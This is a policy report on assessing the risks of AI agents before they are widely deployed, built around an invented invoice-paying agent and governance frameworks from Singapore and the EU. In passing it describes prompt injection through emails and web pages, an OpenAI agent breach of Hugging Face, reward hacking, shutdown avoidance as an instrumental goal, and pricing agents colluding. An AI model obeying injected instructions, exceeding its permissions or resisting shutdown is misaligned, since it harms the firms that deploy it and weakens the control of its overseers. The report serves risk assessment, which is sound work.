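# Assessing the risks of AI agents before they become generally capable or widely deployed

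## AI agents, capability thresholds and the timing of risk assessment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, contrasts agents with chatbots. Chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for example by deploying malicious code they generated, but an agent can cause harm directly, such as by breaking into a website.

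Many laws and company policies on the most dangerous AI take effect at a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Agents can cause losses well before they reach that level. Anticipatory assessment means studying a system's risks before it reaches the relevant threshold, or before anyone deploys it at scale. This is difficult because most evidence about a technology comes from using it.

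### How an agent works

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Under this description, agents typically plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

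Take a purchasing agent that a firm sets up to deal with its suppliers' bills. At its centre is a language model, which takes in text and generates text. The firm writes instructions in ordinary English: match each invoice to a purchase order, pay the ones that match, pass the rest to the accounts team. It connects tools that read the mailbox, search the purchase orders and send bank transfers. A memory file holds suppliers' bank details and notes from earlier months. Ordinary software ties all this together and runs a loop:

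1. The software gives the model the instructions, the relevant memory and a list of the tools.
2. The model generates a short plan and a request to use a tool, say to fetch unread mail.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result, here an invoice for €3,200 of paper, to the model's input.
4. With that observation in its input, the model generates the next request, a search for the matching order.
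5. The order turns up and the amounts agree, so the model generates a request to pay. The software checks the request against any limits the firm has set, sends the transfer and returns a confirmation.
6. The loop repeats until no unread invoice remains.

An error early in the loop carries forward because later steps build on earlier results. The text of every email also enters the model's input alongside the firm's instructions, so an outsider can try to steer the agent by sending an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

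IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which a designer can vary. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. For example, an agent can corrupt a database only if it has write access. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person steps in. A firm whose agent makes payments could require approval for every payment, require it only above a set amount, or review the log afterwards.

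Staufer and colleagues set a fairly high bar for inclusion in their catalogue. An agent must reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. They also leave out agents built for a single domain, so an agent that only makes purchases would not be included. Such an agent can still do harm because it pursues a goal and moves money.

### Hazard, risk, capability and affordance

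People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about agents. A hazard is a source of possible harm, while risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes both definitions from safety engineering and adds that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A score on a capability test is therefore one input to an estimate of risk, which also needs to cover who might attack, what they would attack and how the harm would come about.

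A capability is something the model can do, such as reading an invoice in any layout. An affordance is something an agent's surroundings let it do, through tools, permissions and access. IMDA's term "action-space" means much the same as "affordance". Its framework also gives "capabilities" as a synonym for "action-space", but this report avoids that usage.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the firm receives five forged invoices a month, each for €20,000, and the model mistakes one forgery in ten for a genuine invoice, so it accepts an average of 0.5 forgeries a month. In the first arrangement, the agent can read email but cannot make payments. It lists the invoices to pay, and the clerk who makes the transfers catches nine in ten of the remaining forgeries. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × €20,000, or €1,000 a month. If the firm then gives the agent payment rights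 and moves the clerk to other work, the expected loss rises to 0.5 × €20,000, or €10,000 a month.

The risk has increased tenfold, even though the same model is running on the same server. The model would score 90% on a test of spotting forgeries both before and after the change.

Payment rights also create new ways for an agent to cause harm. An instruction hidden in an email could make it send repeated transfers to one account overnight, before anyone reviews the log. The read-only agent cannot make these transfers at all. An average monthly loss does not show this difference, which is a reason to describe the scenarios as well as calculate the average.

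Capability and affordance are harder to separate in practice than in the example, because some tools raise test scores. A model that can search the purchase orders will spot forgeries that it would miss from the email alone. Developers therefore tend to define a capability as what a model can do with suitable tools. Payment rights are easier to classify, since being able to send money doesn't make the model better at reading invoices.

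### Three kinds of general capability threshold

A general capability threshold is based on overall ability, or a proxy for it, not on a single task or use. Writers apply the idea to three rather different things.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that match or outdo people across a broad range of mental work, and they note that no definition is universally accepted. Mark Gubrud's early definition, from 1997, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system could plausibly meet the 2023 definition but not the 1997 one. A rule that took effect only once AGI was reached would first need to specify which definition applies and how to measure whether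 a system meets it.

**Training-compute cut-offs in law.** The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Legislators like compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested, but it is a crude measure of ability. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare across laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

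**Danger levels in developers' safety policies.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, reaching this level means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Such levels usually cover only one domain of danger, so "general" fits them loosely. They belong with the other two because they apply to the model itself, whatever job its owner later gives it.

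The purchasing agent can lose the firm a lot of money while staying below all of these thresholds. It only needs to read an email and fill in a form, which doesn't require human-level breadth. Its model may have been trained with a tenth of the compute specified in the AI Act, and may be very bad at finding security flaws. None of the thresholds depends on whether the agent can send a bank transfer. IMDA gives other examples of harm from malfunction alone, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date, leaking customer records and deleting a production codebase. An outside attacker can also use an agent to cause harm deliberately.

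These thresholds are meant for catastrophes, and ordinary commercial law can deal with invoice fraud at a single firm. But Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their catalogue run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A trick that works on one firm's agent may therefore work on thousands of others at about the same time, and the combined losses may not be tolerable even if each firm's loss would be on its own.

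Public documents do little to fill the gap. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model, and 135 of the 240 safety-related entries had no public information. The researchers relied on public material and correspondence with developers and ran no tests, so some companies may have done evaluations they did not publish. Buyers cannot use unpublished evaluations to learn how an agent behaves when it is allowed to make payments.

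### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a well-known problem with assessing a technology early. He observed that while a technology is young and people could still control it, they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

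Both halves apply to the purchasing agent. In the first week, the firm could switch it off without disruption, but the agent has handled only forty invoices, and nobody has seen it fail. Two years later, the firm has a long record of the agent's failures, but switching it off would be difficult because the firm has let its accounts clerks go and its suppliers have rebuilt their billing around the way the agent works.

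Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can find a mistake and easily undo it, and he suggested several ways to achieve this: keep several technical options open, make performance less sensitive to error, manage entrenchment as it sets in, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones, because they leave more room to change course. Dependence on three model families fits poorly with this advice.

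His answer to the shortage of early knowledge is also useful. People who know little about a new technology may still know a good deal about the kind of decisions it involves. No one has decades of experience with AI purchasing agents, but accountants have long dealt with forged invoices and know not to let one person both approve a bill and pay it. A firm can apply that rule from the first day it uses an agent.

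### Rules before harm and rules after it

The dilemma also affects law, because legislators have to choose when a rule should apply. Some rules apply before any harm occurs, requiring a test, a licence, a safety review or a spending limit as a condition of building or using a system. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies assess risks before both training and deployment. They cite a survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that AGI companies should do so before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training. Such rules face Collingridge's first problem, because legislators have to guess what will go wrong and may burden harmless uses or miss the dangerous ones.

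Retrospective regulation acts only after harm has occurred, through liability, fines or enforcement orders. Its great advantage is that it deals with known events. If an agent empties someone's account, for example, a court can learn what the agent did without having had to predict it. Liability also has some effect before harm occurs, because a firm that expects to pay for losses has a reason to prevent them.

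That incentive weakens when the loss is larger than the firm's assets, or when no payment can repair the harm. It weakens further when nobody knows who will have to pay. For the purchasing agent, those who might have to pay include the model's developer, the vendor who wrote the surrounding software, the firm that granted the payment rights and the bank that executed the transfer. *Governing AI Agents* lists liability among five unresolved issues because no settled framework allocates responsibility among these parties.

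Most real systems combine the two. A duty to report incidents, for example, starts from one harm and aims to prevent the next.

### What "before" means in late 2026

AI agents are already in use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

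It is less clear how much freedom companies give their agents. A November study by the research publisher PYMNTS found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks, whether with approval or alone; 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) suggests much less caution. It reports a survey of 3,600 managers, more than half of whom said their AI systems can complete a whole process without anyone's approval, or at least act within set rules without regular checks. However, that survey also covered chatbots and predictive software, and it recorded what managers believed their own teams were running. Its most worrying finding is that a quarter of the companies that had deployed AI quickly reported losing track of what their systems could see or do, or of agents' permissions.

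In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that in August, 56% of companies deploying autonomous agents allowed them to make certain changes to live software based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered. Still, it suggests that companies can reduce agents' permissions as well as expand them, which Collingridge would have welcomed.

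At least one developer has also built a model that reached a danger level the developer had set itself. In its September post, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company was already revising the policy that contains this level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite in August, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

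Assessing the risks of AI agents "before" deployment now has to mean assessing them before each new capability threshold, grant of permissions or increase in scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a similar approach. A model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it is released to outside customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is OpenAI's account of its own procedure, and OpenAI itself judges whether the protections are sufficient.

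The firm with the purchasing agent can do the same on a small scale by retesting the agent when the vendor changes the model, when someone proposes raising the payment limit, and when head office wants to expand its use from one branch to forty. Raising the limit may take an administrator only a minute, so the firm has to decide in advance that the change needs a review.

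## The 2023 attempt to foresee harms from more agentic systems

When an agent is too new to have a record of failures, an assessor can still examine its properties, such as how much it does without instructions or human intervention. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) tried this for a whole class of systems. They presented the work in June 2023, before such systems were in wide public use. One of their examples was AutoGPT, a new program that chained calls to a language model to carry out a task on someone's computer.

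### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues decline to draw a line between agents and other software. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
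- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and finds the papers itself. This saves work, but the user no longer decides which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

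The paper contains no scale, so anyone applying the definitions has to use judgement. Reasonable ratings for a search engine, a chatbot and the purchasing agent might look like this:

| | Search engine | Chatbot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the user chooses each query and link | Medium: the user asks for a letter and the model works out the wording | Medium: the firm sets the payment rules but not how to read each invoice |
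| Directness of impact | Low: a person reads the results and acts | Low: a person reads the reply and acts | High with payment rights, low if a clerk makes the transfers |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: developers tune the ranking to measures such as clicks | Medium: developers train the model partly on human ratings | High: the loop runs until no unread invoice remains |
| Long-term planning | Low: it handles each query separately | Low: it can write a plan but doesn't carry it out | Medium: each step builds on the last, but only within one batch of invoices |

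The purchasing agent differs most from the chatbot in directness of impact, which the firm controls. If the firm withdraws the agent's payment rights, this rating falls from high to low. The expected loss in the earlier forged-invoice example also depended on those rights, so the rating helps the assessor identify a permission worth examining.

The four ratings describe a hazard but don't measure its risk, which also depends on how large the loss would be and how likely it is. The agent would get the same ratings if the forged invoices were for €20 each, or if nobody ever sent one.

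Usage data show how far autonomy and risk can diverge. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An assessor who ranked these two tasks by autonomy alone would have examined the health checks first, although they were rated less risky. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

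Ratings also apply to a particular configuration of a product, because the same product can behave differently in different modes. On Staufer and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale, ordinary chat is at level 1, while the same product's "deep research" mode can be anywhere from level 3 to level 5.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) revised the list. They rate systems on autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and efficacy (how far it can change its surroundings). ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality and 2 for efficacy. A Waymo self-driving car, which can do fewer kinds of tasks but can injure someone, gets 2 for generality and 4 for efficacy.

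### The case for assessing early

Chan and colleagues needed to show that more agentic systems were coming and that companies would use them. To support the first claim, they cited progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Systems trained this way had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, and one that also used a language model had reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Researchers had also found that performance improves fairly predictably with more computing power and data, so further progress did not depend on a breakthrough. Agency might also increase unintentionally, as a side effect of better general ability.

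"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" described a financial incentive to deploy more agentic systems, which need less human labour and can find solutions that nobody would have thought to prescribe. It also noted that armed forces worry about falling behind their rivals, and that researchers and companies gain prestige from developing these systems. It found few barriers, describing their development as effectively unregulated, with no clear possibility of regulation in the near future.

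One objection is that deployed AI systems often don't work, which ought to put buyers off. The authors agreed that failures were likely but thought hype and investment would outweigh them. Another objection is that predicting more agentic systems makes them look inevitable and so excuses the people building them. The authors replied that someone can campaign to ban a system while studying how to limit its harm in case the campaign fails.

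The forecast about deployment has held up well, as the surveys of companies now scaling agents show. The forecast about regulation has held up less well, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its frontier-model law in 2025, though neither was written mainly to address agents.

### Does the word "agent" hide the people responsible?

People usually hold an agent responsible for what it does, so calling software an agent can make it seem to blame for harm. Critics whom Chan and colleagues cite call AI agency a myth that hides the human choices and labour behind a system. More recently, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like descriptions could draw lawmakers into debates about AI personhood and shift responsibility away from the organisations that build and run the systems. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a review of official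 definitions, criticises similar language in government guidance, including Singapore's framework, which describes AI as simulating human traits such as reasoning and planning.

Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate. For example, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee acted. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. In their view, people who rule out machine agency by definition will fail to notice when they are handing decisions to a machine. They also want people to look beyond individual blame to the economic incentives and company cultures that drive development.

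At least one company has tried to avoid liability by blaming its AI system, as the critics feared. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

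That document analyses AB 316, a California bill to bar that excuse. Under the bill, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence, such as evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. According to AGORA's *California AB 316*, a machine-generated summary of the law, the enacted version expressly allows such evidence, along with evidence that other parties share the fault. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

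The law supports the authors' reply that software can act with little human direction while a company remains liable for the result. But the comparison with employment works best when there is one employer. The purchasing agent has several companies behind it, and each can blame the others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that current designs for such arrangements make responsibility neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case, an AI system that keeps running once nobody can identify its owner, where the employment comparison doesn't help because there is no employer to sue.

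### The named harms and the record so far

Chan and colleagues expected systemic and delayed harms, which build up across society from decisions that look trivial one at a time. Their examples included a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up housing costs across the United States. They also warned that recommendation systems trained on long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences and beliefs.

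In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a related effect, exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

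That fits the mechanism described in 2023, since training a system to win people's approval can work against those same people. The evidence is limited because the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and the mix of people submitting ratings may have changed. It also comes from a conversational AI assistant, which rates low on directness and planning, so this kind of harm doesn't require a highly agentic system. The broader forecast is too vague to test because it has no date or measure.

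**Loss of collective decision-making power.** The fear was that people would hand over functions such as setting taxes, perhaps gradually, until they could no longer understand or control the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops this into a fuller argument, in which competition alone displaces people from work, decision-making and culture without any AI system seeking power. The paper doesn't measure whether this process has begun. Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, one conversation at a time, so their results don't show whether it has either.

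This harm has not been borne out so far, and the available figures on delegation are fairly reassuring. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls it studied appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Experienced users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, which is very different from setting tax policy.

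**Concentration of power.** Chan and colleagues thought large industrial laboratories would profit most, because scaling up a model is expensive but easier than finding a new idea. Their market forecast has proved correct. Three model families dominate the catalogue that Staufer and colleagues compiled. Nine of its 30 agents let customers choose between providers, which reduces dependence on any one company but not on the group. Chan and colleagues also feared a concentration of political power, which market share doesn't measure. The figures also don't show that agency caused the market concentration.

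**Harms yet to be identified.** Nobody can check this category as a forecast, because any unforeseen harm would fit it. But the authors named two mechanisms that could produce such harms. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of its success. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled to collect points and never finished the course. The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any other goal. The authors had evidence that some training made language models express such goals more often, but they cautioned that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a much harder test of both mechanisms.

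The most obvious omission by Chan and colleagues is the outside attacker. They do not discuss prompt injection, which Staufer and colleagues found was central to documented security incidents, particularly in agents that operate a web browser. In one case, text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Perplexity's browser, Comet.

The four characteristics help explain the omission because they describe how a system pursues its goal but not who else can write into its input. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails could get the same ratings as one that reads only orders typed by the firm's own staff, but a stranger can send instructions only to the first.

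Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) started instead from known harms. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, they reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described there into five groups. One group, quality-of-service harms, occurs when systems work worse for some people than for others. This category might prompt the firm to check whether its agent keeps rejecting invoices with unusual layouts from small suppliers, a check that none of the four characteristics would suggest. However, such a list includes only harms that someone has already described, and the researchers acknowledge that any classification draws attention to some problems at the expense of others.

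### How specific a forecast needs to be

Concentration was the easiest to check of the harms named in 2023, because someone could count how many agents used each model. A more specific forecast might have been that at least 80% of prominent agents would run on models from three companies by the end of 2025. That forecast could have turned out false, and regulators would have known from it what data to collect.

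Inside the firm, too, the accounts manager can't act on a warning about "delayed harms". But suppose an assessor predicts that within three months of gaining payment rights, the agent will pay at least one invoice to a bank account that a fraudster supplied by email. The manager can then require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes the stored bank details. If she leaves the process alone, three months of payment records will show whether the assessor was right.

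Specific forecasts are wrong more often than general ones, and a list of them leaves out harms nobody imagined. Chan and colleagues recommended small experiments and simulations before deployment, but warned that finding no harm in them doesn't show that a system is safe.

How detailed a warning must be depends on the decision it informs. A broad warning can justify keeping a log of an agent's payments, which costs little and is easy to stop. Chan and colleagues also suggested a more drastic measure, barring systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as finance and health care. A later proposal would prohibit certain long-term planning agents. Without a scale for agency, the firm could not tell whether its purchasing agent was above Chan and colleagues' threshold, and a regulator could not enforce it.

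## Choosing which risks to assess: the EU code of practice and Singapore's framework for agents

A specific forecast takes time to make and check, so an assessor has to choose which harms to forecast. Two official documents offer lists to start from, though the lists barely overlap. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is for companies that develop general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA first published in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents.

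### The EU code: four fixed risks and a search for others

The Code is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act for models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk has three essential features. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

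The chapter names four such risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting security flaws automatically.
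- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that developers must always assess these four risks. They must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the process applies to each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

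The search for other risks has three steps:

1. The developer compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to economic security and concentration of power. The developer also has to consider past incidents and near misses.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Besides the three essential features, the Code lists six that contribute: the risk grows with capability, grows with the number of users, moves quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. Possible sources include the model's tendencies, its access to tools and the level of human oversight.
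3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. For these, and for the four named risks, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates probability and severity, and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer could easily exclude discrimination at the third step. The Code lists it as an example, so the developer has to consider it. But much weaker models also discriminate, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. That would be harder to argue for discrimination that only an advanced model could carry out, such as treating people differently based on ethnicity inferred from scattered records. The four named risks don't have to pass this test.

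The chapter applies to models, not the systems other companies build with them, but a developer still has to test its model with tools like those it expects customers to connect. If the developer knows that firms will let the model make payments, for example, testing the model alone isn't enough.

### Singapore's five failures

IMDA wrote its framework for the firm at the other end of the chain. The original version from IMDA lists five harmful outcomes when an agent malfunctions:

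- Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping a required approval.
- Biased or unfair actions treat groups of people unfairly, for instance in hiring or in choosing suppliers.
- Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data.
- Disruption to connected systems includes overwhelming another system with requests.

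According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, this framework is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, also knew of no other formal framework dedicated to agents. However, they searched academic databases and reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles, so they could easily have missed new government guidance.

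In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5. The new version kept the five failures and added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. It also added two factors that make failure more likely: a complex system, and an agent that an outside company provides or operates. The purchasing agent's vendor is one such company, and the firm may be unable to see how the vendor's software handles the firm's data.

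### The purchasing agent on both lists

Eight things that could go wrong with the purchasing agent show how differently the lists work:

| What happens | EU Code's four named risks | Singapore's five failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a forged invoice | None | Erroneous action |
| An instruction hidden in an email triggers transfers overnight | None | Unauthorised action |
| The agent keeps rejecting small suppliers' invoices because of their layout | None | Biased or unfair action |
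| The agent emails one supplier's bank details to another | None | Data breach |
| The agent retries a transfer thousands of times and overloads the bank's system | None | Disruption to connected systems |
| One hidden instruction works on thousands of firms' agents | Cyber offence, if the attackers used a model to run the campaign | Unauthorised action, but each firm sees only its own case |
| The firm instructs the agent to pay small suppliers late | None | None: the agent follows its instructions |
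| The firm lets its accounts clerks go | None | None: the agent works as intended |

The Code's named risks leave out nearly everything here because they are catastrophes, and a single firm's losses are too small to qualify. The Code's procedure for identifying other risks might still cover the attack on thousands of firms, because economic security is one of the Code's examples and such an attack would move quickly, be hard to reverse and grow with the number of users. But the risk must again be specific to high-impact capabilities. A fairly weak model can pay invoices, so a developer could reasonably leave this risk out.

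Singapore's list includes the first five, but it covers only malfunctions. None of its five failures describes a firm deliberately using an agent to pressure its suppliers.

The list also sorts failures by outcome, which can hide their causes. A misread invoice and a successful attack can both cause the same wrong transfer, but reading invoices more accurately would prevent the first and might do nothing about the second. To find attacks, IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which the assessor sets out the steps an attacker could take, and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system. For the purchasing agent, the trace would start with a supplier's email and might lead through the memory file that holds bank details to a payment to the wrong account weeks later.

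### Failures between agents

The January version of Singapore's framework mentioned only two effects of agents working together, cascading mistakes and unpredictable outcomes, and treated them as sources of the other risks. In May, IMDA described more of them:

- In a cascade, one mistake grows as it passes through later steps. An agent that invents a stock figure can cause others to order far too much.
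- In miscoordination, agents on the same task interpret it differently.
- In a conflict, agents have incompatible goals. One might grant refunds to settle complaints while another blocks them to protect revenue.
- In collusion, agents' behaviour appears coordinated although nobody told them to coordinate. Rival sellers' pricing agents could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones.
- Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation creates agents faster than it can keep track of them.

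The EU Code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as model tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk, and interactions with other AI systems as another source. Developers must therefore consider these when identifying risks, but multi-agent failure isn't one of the four risks they must always assess.

Testing each agent separately can miss these failures. Suppose the firm adds a second agent to check the invoices that the first one accepts, and each agent wrongly accepts one forgery in ten. If their mistakes were independent, one forgery in a hundred would get past both, and with five forged invoices a month of €20,000 each, the firm would lose an average of €1,000 a month. The accountants' rule against letting one person both approve and pay a bill relies on a similar assumption, that the two people can disagree. But if both agents run on the same model, they may well make the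 same mistakes. In the worst case, the second agent accepts every forgery that the first one accepted, and the average loss stays at €10,000 a month. Both agents would still score 90% on the test of spotting forgeries.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of agents. If head office gives each of its forty branches an agent, and any two can exchange messages, there are 780 pairs. Most of those pairs may be harmless, but the number is a reason to test some agents together. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. Researchers have studied collusion by conventional pricing algorithms, but work on collusion by agents built on language models is at an earlier stage.

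It is also unclear who should look for collusion between companies. Each company sees what its own agent pays or charges, and the developer may supply the model to both without knowing that they trade with each other. A competition authority, or the operator of a marketplace where the agents trade, is better placed to notice that prices have risen together, but neither official list makes either of them responsible for checking.

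### Two systematic ways to search

An official list of risks can only be a starting point, because an agent's risks depend on what it does and where it operates. Two groups of researchers have proposed more methodical ways to search for risks.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They index hazards by the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances and the domain in which harm would occur. For the purchasing agent, an assessor might note that the model can write convincing emails, knows how firms approve payments, has access to the bank account and could harm suppliers as well as the firm. The assessor then looks for ways each entry could lead to harm, and can find more by considering the entries together. For example, a model that writes convincing emails and knows approval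 procedures could persuade a manager to raise its payment limit.

The assessor then rates likelihood and severity in broad bands, because nobody knows enough to give precise figures. Suppose she puts the chance of a fraud at between 1% and 10% a year and the loss at between €10,000 and €100,000. The expected loss is between €100 and €10,000 a year. Even with this hundredfold range, she can tell that a safeguard that prevents the fraud for €50 a year is worth buying. She would need a better estimate to decide on one that costs €3,000 a year.

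Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework starts from the parts of the agent. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, designed it for organisations with too many agents to study each one from scratch. Two of the authors work at GovTech, the government's technology agency. An organisation applies the framework in five steps:

1. It lists the agent's components (model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how agents connect, what each may do and who monitors them) and its capabilities. Khoo and colleagues use "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools, so they include payment rights, which are an affordance in the usual sense.
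2. For each of these elements, it considers three ways to fail: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
3. It links each failure to at least one of nine categories of harm, such as data loss, fraud or discrimination, and enters the result in a risk register.
4. It scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and keeps the risks that reach a minimum on both.
5. It adopts the safeguards that the register recommends for those risks.

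The framework pairs 20 elements with three ways to fail, which gives 60 combinations to check, though some make no sense. For the purchasing agent, all three failures apply to the element "business transactions". The agent might misread an amount, a fraudster might redirect a payment by email, or the bank's software might wrongly report that a transfer failed, so that the agent pays twice. Assessors who focus on the model can easily overlook the last of these.

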